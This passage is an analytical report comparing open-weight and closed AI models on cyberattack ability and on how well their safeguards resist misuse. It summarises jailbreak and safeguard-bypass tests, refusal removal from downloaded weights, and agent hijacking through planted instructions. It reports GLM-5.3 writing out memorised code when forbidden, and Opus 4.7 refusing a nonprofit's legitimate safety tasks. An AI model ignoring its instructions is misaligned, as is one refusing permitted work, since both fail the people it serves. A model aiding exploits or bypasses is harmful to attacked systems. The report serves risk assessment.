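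GLM-5.3 also reached the top level of exploit on eight of the 41 flaws in the Japanese test. That level requires only control of what the program executes next, but GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the eight. Opus 4.8 reached that level on one flaw and GLM-5.2 on none. The 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or under $17 per flaw, and took about 74 hours.

The Japanese institute nearly published the opposite finding. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 flags, below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings in the software that passes messages to the model, which controlled whether the model's earlier reasoning was preserved and whether its reasoning mode was on. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

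Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for this work of getting a model to show its full ability. The same weights scored almost 14 times higher after a change that a competent attacker might make in an afternoon. The institute re-ran only the two GLM models with the new settings, so the comparison with Opus 4.8 isn't quite even. Even with CAISI's higher score, though, Opus 4.8 is well behind GLM-5.3.

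Anthropic ran its own comparison with Mythos Preview in September. Fasano and colleagues counted 50 working browser exploits from GLM-5.3 in 410 attempts (12%) and 56 from Mythos Preview in the same number of attempts (14%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Z.ai and Anthropic both had a reason to report a small gap. A small gap makes Z.ai's model look good. Anthropic's commercial interest is less clear, because a finding that a free model nearly matches one it restricts is bad advertising but supports its argument that openly releasing such models is dangerous. The CAISI and Japanese results therefore matter more, and their findings on building exploits agree.

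The gap looks wider on long attacks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents, which require a model to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once. In one or more of these, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, coordinated several machines and repaired its own scripts. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model.

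OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The two sets of scenarios weren't identical, so the exact ratio between the models' results means little, but only a very large difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap. Irregular also noted that GLM-5.3's results followed a progression it had first seen in closed models with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is treated as a match for GPT-5.2, the lag on long attacks is about eight months, twice the estimate from the exploit tests.

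eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai attributed the whole improvement to further training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. A developer can apparently more than double an ExploitBench score in two months without building a larger model. Defenders extrapolating from earlier releases would have had little warning of this.

### Four months, seven months or none

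Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days later. If GLM-5.3 does match Mythos Preview at building exploits, it lagged by a little over four months, measured by announcement dates. That is close to CAISI's estimate, which AsiaOne reported as around four months behind leading American systems.

Attackers can't use a model that has only been announced, and Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The time from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to the public release of those weights was therefore about 143 days, or 4.7 months. That was the head start for the defenders whom Anthropic admitted to Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that these defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

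The lag disappears when measured from the date the public could use each model. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from commercial release. GLM-5.3 therefore reached the public first. During those 143 days, a hospital outside Glasswing could benefit from other people's repairs, but it could not test its own systems with a model this strong before criminals could download one.

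| Starting date | End date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview announced, 7 April | GLM-5.3 announced, 14 August | 129 days |
| Mythos Preview reaches selected defenders, 7 April | GLM-5.3 weights public, about 28 August | about 143 days |
| Mythos Preview available to the public: not by 28 August | GLM-5.3 weights public, about 28 August | none |

The newest published estimate of the lag is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that GLM-5.3 is level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The comparison uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploit building.

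Part of the disagreement with CAISI may come from how unevenly closed models have improved. On Epoch's index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. An open-weight model that equals it has a measured lag of about four months, but one that scores slightly lower is matched with closed models from January or February, which gives a lag of six or seven months.

The estimated lag also depends on the date from which it is counted. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that "today's best open-weight model" scored about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from that day gives late March to late April, a period that includes Mythos Preview's announcement, while counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February.

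*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of the gap in general ability, describes the difficulty of assigning a date to a lag. DeepSeek R1 passed a threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, but it is unclear whether that gap should be dated to the first model or the second. The gap usually grows between open releases, then drops suddenly when a new open-weight model arrives.

The same analysis describes a bias it calls the winner's curse. The first model to pass a threshold often had a lucky run. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances to pass early by luck, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

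Hacking ability may also spread more slowly than ability in general. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months on its general index in the first months of 2026, compared with Barry's six to seven months for hacking. A Lyptus Research study of 291 hacking tasks, covered by The Decoder, put open models about 5.7 months behind. It measured ability by the length of the tasks a model can manage, based on how long they would take a human, and found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On those figures, an open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

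### How the choice of test changes the answer

A lag is only meaningful on tasks that are hard but not impossible for both models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of tests to compare models from different periods, because every test reflects the period in which it was made. On one set of school competition mathematics problems, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 97.8% and Mythos Preview 95.0%, but the problems were too easy for both models to show which was better. The Last Ones is also becoming too easy. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed it, two of them in at least six of ten runs.

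Public tests can also be contaminated, meaning that the model may have seen the answers in training. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On CAISI's own private test, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. The tests involve different kinds of programming, so contamination may not fully explain why the gap is wider on the private one. But on a test it considered uncontaminated, CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which GLM-5.2 had roughly equalled at hacking.

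Irregular tested directly for contamination by planting flaws in open-source code, asking GLM-5.3 to find them and reviewing records of successful runs. Pogorelec reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change without understanding why it is dangerous. The model repeatedly wrote out remembered code even when Irregular forbade it.

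Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so it isn't clear that contamination makes the lag look shorter. It does make the absolute scores a less reliable measure of how well models find unknown flaws. For attacks on known flaws, memory distorts the scores less, because criminals can use an answer the model remembers.

The amount of computing a model gets can matter more than how far it lags. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex could manage tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. If task length doubles every 5.7 months, that improvement equals about ten months of progress. An attacker might therefore do better with an older model than with the newest one if the older model gets five times as many tokens, at least on the kinds of task Lyptus chose.

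CAISI also switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Its scores therefore estimate the completion rate if unblocked in the earlier formula and leave out the share of attempts that a developer blocks.

All of these tests are easier for the attacker than a well-run network would be. AISI's ranges have no security staff watching and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to the goal. The Japanese institute tested exploits against V8 without the sandbox that a browser uses to contain a successful attack. Live defenders would probably lower every model's score, but nobody has shown whether they would increase or reduce the lag. Models that set off fewer alarms might lose much less.

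Many real targets have no such defences, though. UK AISI and CAISI judged from Kimi K3's one complete run that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The lack of defenders makes the test more realistic for those networks.

Epoch AI's November experiment with GLM-5.3 tested whether the model was good enough for a particular attack, rather than how far it lagged. Browser makers often publish a fix in their source code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for Firefox, and the model turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the experiment as a controlled test and put the number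 of Firefox users at over 200 million.

Lee's result holds whether GLM-5.3 is four months behind or seven. A stronger closed model might have done the same job faster or more reliably, but Firefox users would be exposed to this attack either way until their update arrived. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can reduce that exposure by shortening the time between publishing a repair and delivering it.

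## Testing whether safeguards stop malicious users

Capability scores don't measure what share of attempts at misuse safeguards block. Evaluators estimate that share by sending a model requests it should refuse and counting the refusals.

A refusal rate is easy to misread because it depends heavily on the test's design. Testers can state a criminal purpose or keep the wording neutral, ask single questions or set a long task, leave the developer's filters on or turn them off, and use the developer's own service or run downloaded weights themselves.

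### Safeguards in the model and around it

Evaluators call refusal training a model-level safeguard, because it comes with the weights. System-level safeguards are those the developer runs around the model, such as a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks any that look dangerous.

On the developer's own service, an attacker has to get past both layers, so their effects multiply:

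share that gets through = (1 − share the model refuses) × (1 − share of the rest that filters block)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model refuses 90% of malicious requests and filters block 90% of those it would have answered. If the developer hosts the model behind those filters, 1% of malicious requests get an answer. If users run the model on their own hardware without the filters, 10% do.

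| How the attacker uses the model | Model refuses | Filters block | Gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's service | 90% | 90% of the rest | 1% |
| Downloaded, unchanged | 90% | Nothing | 10% |
| Downloaded, refusals removed | About 0% | Nothing | About 100% |

The real figure is probably higher than 1%, because a request that looks innocent enough to get past the model's training is also more likely to get past a filter. If filters caught only half of the requests the model let through, 5% of all attempts would succeed.

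In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tested the safeguards of each model in the form available to the public. It accessed GPT-5.5 and three versions of Anthropic's Opus through cloud services, with their filters on. It ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers, without adding filters.

That is a sensible way to measure exposure, because an attacker who picks GLM-5.2 has good reason to avoid Z.ai's filters. It is less useful for comparing how well the companies trained their models, since part of any American advantage may come from filters rather than training. CAISI did not query Z.ai's own service and warned that safeguard results there could differ, so a business considering buying access from Z.ai would need a separate test.

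### Malicious questions and neutral exploit tasks

CAISI put together 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, including planning attacks, developing exploits, sabotage and evading common defences. Each was a single question with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI made the purpose explicit because much security work is dual-use, and it is hard to say that the model should have refused a request that a defender might also have sent.

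CAISI then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to stop a model from refusing requests. For each model, it used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreak.

A model can also appear to comply while giving a useless answer, so CAISI checked how many relevant keywords each answer contained. The best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so any extra compliance would have been less useful to an attacker. Keyword counts are a rough measure, though, because an answer can contain all the right terms and still not work.

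This test somewhat understates how easily an attacker could get past the models' safeguards, because CAISI used one jailbreak per model, whereas an attacker can try all 30 on every question and write new ones. The sample is also small, so each request counts for 3.3 percentage points.

The other hacking test used ten ExploitBench tasks, in which the model must turn a known browser flaw into a working exploit. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. Ten tasks are too few to show that it never would, because a model that refused 26% of such tasks would still have about a one in twenty chance of refusing none of the ten. But safeguards that stopped most attempts would almost certainly have stopped at least one of these.

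The two results are compatible because GLM-5.2's responses seem to depend mainly on users' stated purpose. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with attacks when a request isn't openly malicious. An attacker has no reason to state a criminal purpose, so the exploit tasks better indicate how the model would respond to a competent criminal, while the 30 questions better indicate how it would respond to someone careless or inexperienced.

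Task length, as well as wording, may explain the difference. The malicious requests were single questions, while the exploit tasks were long jobs in which many steps, such as reading code or running a program, look like ordinary software work. CAISI changed the wording and the length together, so its results can't separate their effects. Further tests could use single, neutrally worded questions that request the same information, and long exploit tasks with a stated criminal purpose. If GLM-5.2 also carried out the openly criminal tasks, its refusal training would protect only against attackers who ask single questions.

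Other evaluators found similar results with long or neutral tasks. UK AISI and CAISI reported that safeguards did not stop Moonshot's Kimi K3 from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. AISI described its tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering tasks, but AISI easily got past those refusals.

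The AI safety nonprofit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relied on reporting by TechCrunch. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

SaferAI's result agrees with CAISI's exploit test and adds a contrast with a closed model. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability, but a benchmark cannot measure the ability of a model that refuses to finish it. Any comparison of hacking ability with Opus 4.7 must therefore rest partly on other evidence.

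Refusal training in Chinese open-weight models seems to have improved since 2025. In September of that year, CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 complied with few such requests even under the most effective of 30 jailbreaks. The two evaluations used different requests and jailbreaks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. It may also reflect progress at Z.ai more than among Chinese developers in general, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested.

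The newer models can do more harm when they comply. A model that answers almost every malicious question but can't build a working exploit may be less dangerous than one that refuses those questions but builds the exploit. The better refusal rate alone therefore doesn't show that the risk fell between 2025 and 2026.

### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues found in Anthropic's tests that simulated attackers using simple techniques could bypass the newer GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

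Even at the bottom of that range, an attacker gets plenty of usable help. When Anthropic measured exploit building, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts, or about one working exploit for every eight attempts. If safeguards block 36% of attempts and a blocked attempt costs as much as any other, the attacker needs about 13 attempts per exploit. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's runs cost less than $17 per flaw, and at that price per attempt, the safeguards would add roughly $80 to the cost of an exploit. This rough calculation assumes that the bypass rate and the success rate are independent, but no plausible correction would make the added cost a serious obstacle for a criminal group.

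Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the attacks, the Claude models and the definition of a successful bypass. It may well have trained Claude to resist these attacks, since developers usually defend against the attacks they know. A fairer comparison would have an outside group choose the attacks without telling either company.

The finding about GLM-5.3 is nevertheless credible, because it fits what CAISI and SaferAI found when they tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on exploit tasks. It is harder to reconcile with GLM-5.2's good performance on openly malicious questions. GLM-5.3 may be worse at refusing, or Anthropic's techniques may have differed from the public jailbreaks that CAISI used. A bypass rate under one set of techniques can't be directly compared with a compliance rate under another, so the two results don't show that Z.ai's refusal training got worse.

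According to eWeek, Z.ai said it would use its two-week delay for safety evaluations and security hardening. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), took the delay as a sign that China's practices for managing open-weight risk were "becoming more sophisticated". The process may have become more sophisticated, but the safeguards it produced in those two weeks could not withstand simple techniques.

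Anthropic's finding about its own models is weaker evidence. Simple attacks failed against Claude, but expert ones might succeed, as one did against GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's red-teamers (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many different requests. It drew prohibited content from GPT-5.5 for every malicious query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks.

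So a closed model with filters, such as GPT-5.5, can also fail 100% of the time. But bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards took experts, while simple techniques were enough for GLM-5.3. Another difference is that OpenAI could update its safeguards for every user at once, and it did so afterwards. It is less clear whether the update worked, because a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

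A bypass rate alone does not show how much effort an attacker needs. A model whose safeguards fail after five attempts and one whose safeguards fail after 5,000 may both have a bypass rate of 100%, though the second is a much greater obstacle to most criminals. Evaluators could instead report how the success rate rises with the number of attacks tried. CAISI already does this in its automated searches for a different kind of attack, which makes an AI agent act against its own user.

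Developers can also pay or simply invite outsiders to look for weaknesses. Anthropic launched a programme on HackerOne, a site where security researchers report flaws, for people who find possible cyber jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model. The programme suggests that Anthropic does not consider its own failure to break a model conclusive.

The closed models in CAISI's safeguard tests all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the results don't show how well safeguards work at Google, xAI, Meta or Mistral. A developer that keeps its model closed can filter requests, but its filters may not be effective. A model with weak filters could be an attacker's best option among the closed models.

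### Why results for open weights are lower bounds

For an open-weight model, these bypass and compliance rates are lower bounds on what a determined attacker can achieve. CAISI notes that its tests measure resistance to prompts, and that people who host a model themselves can bypass its safeguards no matter how well it resists prompts. CAISI did not test any copy of GLM-5.2 with its refusal training removed.

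An attacker with the weights can choose whichever works better:

attacker's success rate = the higher of (success by prompting, success after modifying the model)

Testing with prompts measures only how often the unmodified model complies with harmful requests. If that rate is 5%, the rate for an attacker who can modify the model could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, but if it is 100%, modification can't raise it. For open-weight models, compliance is therefore much more informative than refusal. GLM-5.2's refusals of openly malicious questions reveal little about what a skilled attacker could get from it. It refused none of the exploit tasks, however, so such an attacker might not need to modify it at all.

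Anthropic's commercial interest therefore matters less than it first appears when judging the risk from the most serious attackers. Even if its testers had exaggerated badly and the real bypass rate for GLM-5.3 were 20% rather than 64%, someone able to remove the model's refusals would still face almost none. The accuracy of the 64% figure matters more when judging the risk from people who can write a prompt but can't modify a model or find a modified copy.

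The bound covers what an attacker could do, not how many people will do it, so refusal training can still prevent a good deal of casual misuse. Removing refusals might also make a model somewhat less capable, which would reduce the help an attacker gets.

For a closed model, the measured rate of successful attacks can be too high if the developer fixes a weakness the week after the test, or too low if an expert finds a new one. Anyone relying on the rate therefore needs to know when the test took place and whether the developer has changed the safeguards since.

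Safeguards against agent hijacking are more durable in open-weight models than other kinds of safeguard. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, so that the agent works against the person using it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 31 public attacks planted in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. When CAISI's automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models.

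Users want protection from hijacking and have no reason to remove it, so these results should hold for downloaded copies too. But it protects only the people who use GLM-5.2, not a hospital that one of them decides to attack.

### What a low refusal rate means for defenders

A model that refuses few requests may be what a defender needs. The ExploitBench tasks, for example, could come from a security team trying to learn how urgently its staff need a browser update. If GLM-5.2 had refused all ten, it would have obstructed both that team and any attacker.

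Anthropic wants defenders to be able to scan their code with its models despite the safeguards. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists code review, security investigations and sorting vulnerabilities by urgency among the jobs that open-weight models can speed up. But organisations that host the model have to manage access, keep logs and monitor its use themselves.

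A refusal rate for malicious requests is hard to interpret without the share of legitimate requests that the safeguards block by mistake. Suppose a service receives 1,000 security requests, of which ten are malicious, and its safeguards block 95% of the malicious ones and 5% of the rest. They block nine or ten malicious requests and about 50 legitimate ones, so roughly five out of every six refusals are mistakes. If the safeguards blocked only 1% of legitimate requests, about half of the refusals would be mistakes.

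These numbers are invented, but the pattern will appear wherever attackers are a small minority of users. CAISI's July assessment does not report any model's rate of mistaken refusals. SaferAI's unfinished benchmark gives a hint of how safeguards affect legitimate users, because Opus 4.7 refused tasks from a nonprofit that was testing its safety, although the same refusals would have been welcome if a criminal had sent the tasks.

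Better training could probably reduce mistakes on requests with a clear purpose. But when an exploit request doesn't indicate whether the user is an attacker or a defender, and the developer knows nothing else about the user, it can block more requests from attackers only by also blocking more from defenders.

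## Judging a developer's security and tolerance for risk

Refusal and bypass rates describe one model on the day of the test. A hospital group or government department that plans a year ahead also needs to estimate how each developer will handle its next model. It can do so by comparing what developers have promised to hold back, what they have released, and how well they secure the models they don't release.

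| Compare | Evidence to collect | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | The developer's frontier safety framework | Which abilities trigger action, and what the developer must then do |
| Record | Release dates, access terms, published test results | What the developer knew about a model when it released it |
| Custody | Security commitments, past breaches, outside reviews | Who could steal the weights or copy the ability |

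Averaging the answers into one grade would hide important failures. A developer's firm promise to withhold a model does little good if thieves can copy the weights, and even excellent security can't protect weights that the developer publishes.

### What the thresholds promise

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the cyber thresholds of the Forum's six members, as worded in January. Most of these thresholds concern a model's ability to help people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or to carry out whole attacks with no human involved.

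The frameworks' wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation, despite their apparent agreement. Several thresholds require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to judge for themselves how much that is. Developers also have no agreed definition of a well-protected target. The frameworks contain little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers, who could do the most harm.

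A hypothetical model, C, shows how much the wording matters. With C's help, a graduate who has studied some offensive security can find serious new flaws in popular software and turn them into exploits almost automatically. An expert team would need about a week to find the same flaws, and no free tool can find them yet. C gets only halfway through an attack on a fully patched company network with multi-factor login.

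| Developer | What the threshold depends on | Verdict on C | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person can find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow | Crossed | Amazon applies "appropriate safeguards" |
| Anthropic | The model significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Probably crossed | Investigation, and perhaps stronger safeguards |
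| Google | The model adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Unclear without an estimate of harm | Mitigations, if crossed |
| Meta | The model can break into a well-protected company network, or find and exploit flaws that would take experts a month or more | Neither outcome reached, though C may count as partial help towards one | Meta stops development only at its "critical" level, if it can't reduce the risk |

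Meta's verdict depends on a one-month condition that the Forum's table omits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes the condition in its quotation of the scenario behind Meta's threshold. Someone who had read only the Forum's table would probably conclude that C had crossed the threshold.

Applying Google's threshold requires a forecast of harm, which no hacking test can supply. Two careful analysts could easily differ by a factor of 50. If one assumes that C gives 500 people a 2% chance each of causing $5 million in damage, the expected harm is $50 million. If the other assumes a 10% chance and $50 million in damage, it is $2.5 billion.

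Amazon's assessment of C could change even if C doesn't. If another developer published an equally capable downloadable model six months later, C would offer little help beyond what is publicly available, and Amazon could argue that C no longer crosses the threshold. It isn't clear that Amazon would count a downloadable model as a public tool, since its own example is internet search. If it did, one developer's open release would weaken another developer's commitment, so weak safeguards could spread even without attackers switching models.

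Of the four thresholds, Anthropic's has the least definite consequence. In the version METR quotes, Anthropic lists cyber operations among the abilities that need investigation and describes the exact threshold and safeguards as "not clear at present". A few months later, it still withheld Mythos Preview from general release. A developer can therefore act cautiously despite having made only a vague commitment, and presumably could also act carelessly after making a precise one.

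OpenAI's wording is stricter for C. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which C does. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Magic, a small developer of coding models, has the most measurable threshold. One of its tests is whether the model makes finding zero-days at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. The larger companies could probably set more exact thresholds too.

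Models have already crossed some of these thresholds. The Forum's report treats the independent discovery of zero-days as a critical escalation point, and within two months Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of them. For the strongest closed models, what the developer has to do after a threshold is crossed now matters more than where the threshold is set. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds a little on what developers must do. It introduces safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and requires reviews as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

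### Developers without a cyber threshold

Twenty companies have agreed to publish a framework under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had done so. The twelve included xAI but not Z.ai, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Mistral. Z.ai and Mistral had both signed the commitments but had not yet published the framework they agreed to.

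A developer without a framework may still test its models, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. But outsiders cannot know beforehand which result would make the developer hold a model back, or check afterwards whether it followed its own rule.

xAI has a framework but no threshold for hacking. It relies on what it calls its "basic refusal policy", on the grounds that third-party assessments put its models below a human professional at realistic offensive tasks. For biology and chemistry, by contrast, xAI sets a number: a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions.

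xAI's reasoning about hacking may have been sound at the time, but it depends on how capable the models are, and they have improved. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests. Equal general scores don't prove equal hacking ability, but they are a good reason to ask xAI for a newer assessment before relying on the old one.

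### How Z.ai handled GLM-5.3

Because there is no framework to go by, Z.ai's conduct is the main evidence of how much risk it accepts. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it knew that the model was far better at attacks than the previous model. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed 105 of the 869 exploit-building tasks in ExploitGym within two hours, while GLM-5.2 completed 29.

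Z.ai trained the model to find security flaws, but said that the growth in its cyber ability was a surprise. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai wanted a model that could find flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them.

Z.ai described its plan as a "staged approach to release". Selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings, and everyone else would get full access in two weeks, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a WIRED article republished by ChinaTechNews. Baptista and Chen add that the company planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users through a trusted access programme.

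That reservation probably could not be enforced once the weights were published. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model.

Its case for publishing anyway was about who gets to defend themselves. Z.ai argued that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, and that a few closed providers shouldn't control them. It backed this up with some practical help:

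- OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws
- an "Open Source Shield" initiative to audit selected open-source projects
- a public list of more than 2,400 flaws that it said its models had found, over 1,000 of them rated critical or high

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI compared the plan to Anthropic's scheme for selected defenders, calling it a "'Project Glasswing' with Chinese characteristics" that treats openness as an asset. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web hosting company Vercel, said the company's engineers had tested GLM-5.3 for scanning sites and expected the model's low cost to help defenders.

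The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. The German site KIberblick noted in *GLM-5.3* that they came with Z.ai's own licence instead of the permissive MIT licence that covers GLM-5.2. The new licence allows local use, modification and commercial use. According to a report on the Chinese news site Ifeng, also titled *GLM-5.3*, it requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service to others. That may lead a few large cloud companies to add filters, but it does nothing about criminals, who fall below the revenue threshold and would ignore the requirement anyway.

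While the main model's weights were on hold, Z.ai released the weights of a smaller relative, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence. DeepLearning.AI gives no hacking scores for Flash, so the release may have been harmless. But a staged release works only if the developer also tests the smaller versions it publishes in the meantime.

Z.ai deserves some credit for delaying the release for two weeks of testing, but the delay is weaker evidence of caution than it looks. Z.ai announced its length before the tests were done and didn't publish what results would make it wait longer or withhold the weights. Testing on those terms can still lead to fixes, but it can't do much to determine whether the model should be released at all.

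The model card reports hacking scores but no results for safeguards, so it doesn't show how much Z.ai repaired. Fasano and colleagues later got past the safeguards most of the time with simple techniques. Either the partners found those weaknesses and Z.ai released the model with them still present, or the partners missed them because two weeks was too short or they were testing other things.

Criticism came mainly from competitors. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models this good at hacking would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He advised organisations to scan their systems with AI before attackers do, and OpenAI sells such AI. The news site Newsroom America (2026), reporting on Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3, described a wider dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours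 caution, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models. Like Anthropic, Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells chips to anyone who runs a model.

DeepLearning.AI thought the alarm might exceed the threat because Kimi K3 had failed in July to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. That was fair evidence about Kimi K3, but it soon stopped being good evidence about open-weight models, because Fasano and colleagues reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself.

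### Protecting withheld weights

A developer that holds a model back has to protect it for as long as the restriction is supposed to last. RAND, an American research organisation, grades that protection by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop.

| RAND security level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
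| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level institutions in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The very best such institutions in most of their top-priority operations |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, puts the leading AI companies at roughly level 3. If that is right, a criminal gang would probably fail to steal the weights of a model like Mythos Preview, but a determined intelligence service might succeed. The estimate is one writer's judgement of the whole industry, not the result of an audit, so it shouldn't be used to rank companies.

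The companies' own claims are mostly about particular controls. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes allowing only approved programs to run, which is a level 4 control. It also describes limits on how fast data can leave its network, although level 4 calls for hardware to enforce those limits. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less detail. Neither company's disclosures amount to a claim that it has reached level 4. In METR's comparison, every policy except that of the Korean company Naver includes measures to secure model weights, but a policy can include such measures without specifying a high level of security.

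Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the weights are large. GLM-5.3, for example, has 753 billion weights, which take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each. If a network lets out only one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost nine days to copy them, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing. At 100 megabytes per second, it would take about two hours. Compression also shortens the time needed. KIberblick gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for running GLM-5.3, and copying a file of that size at one megabyte per second would take two and a half days.

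Bandwidth limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so level 3 covers insiders, meaning staff and others with legitimate access. Contractors' access is also a risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the company announced the model's restricted release. The group could query the model, which is less serious than having its weights because Anthropic could cut off the access. But while the access lasted, it defeated the purpose of the restriction.

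Developers also keep versions of their models that are more dangerous than any they sell. Baptista and Chen report that Mythos 5 is Claude Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed. Companies also commonly keep "helpful-only" models, which have no refusal training and are useful for tests. Anyone who stole one would not need to remove the refusals.

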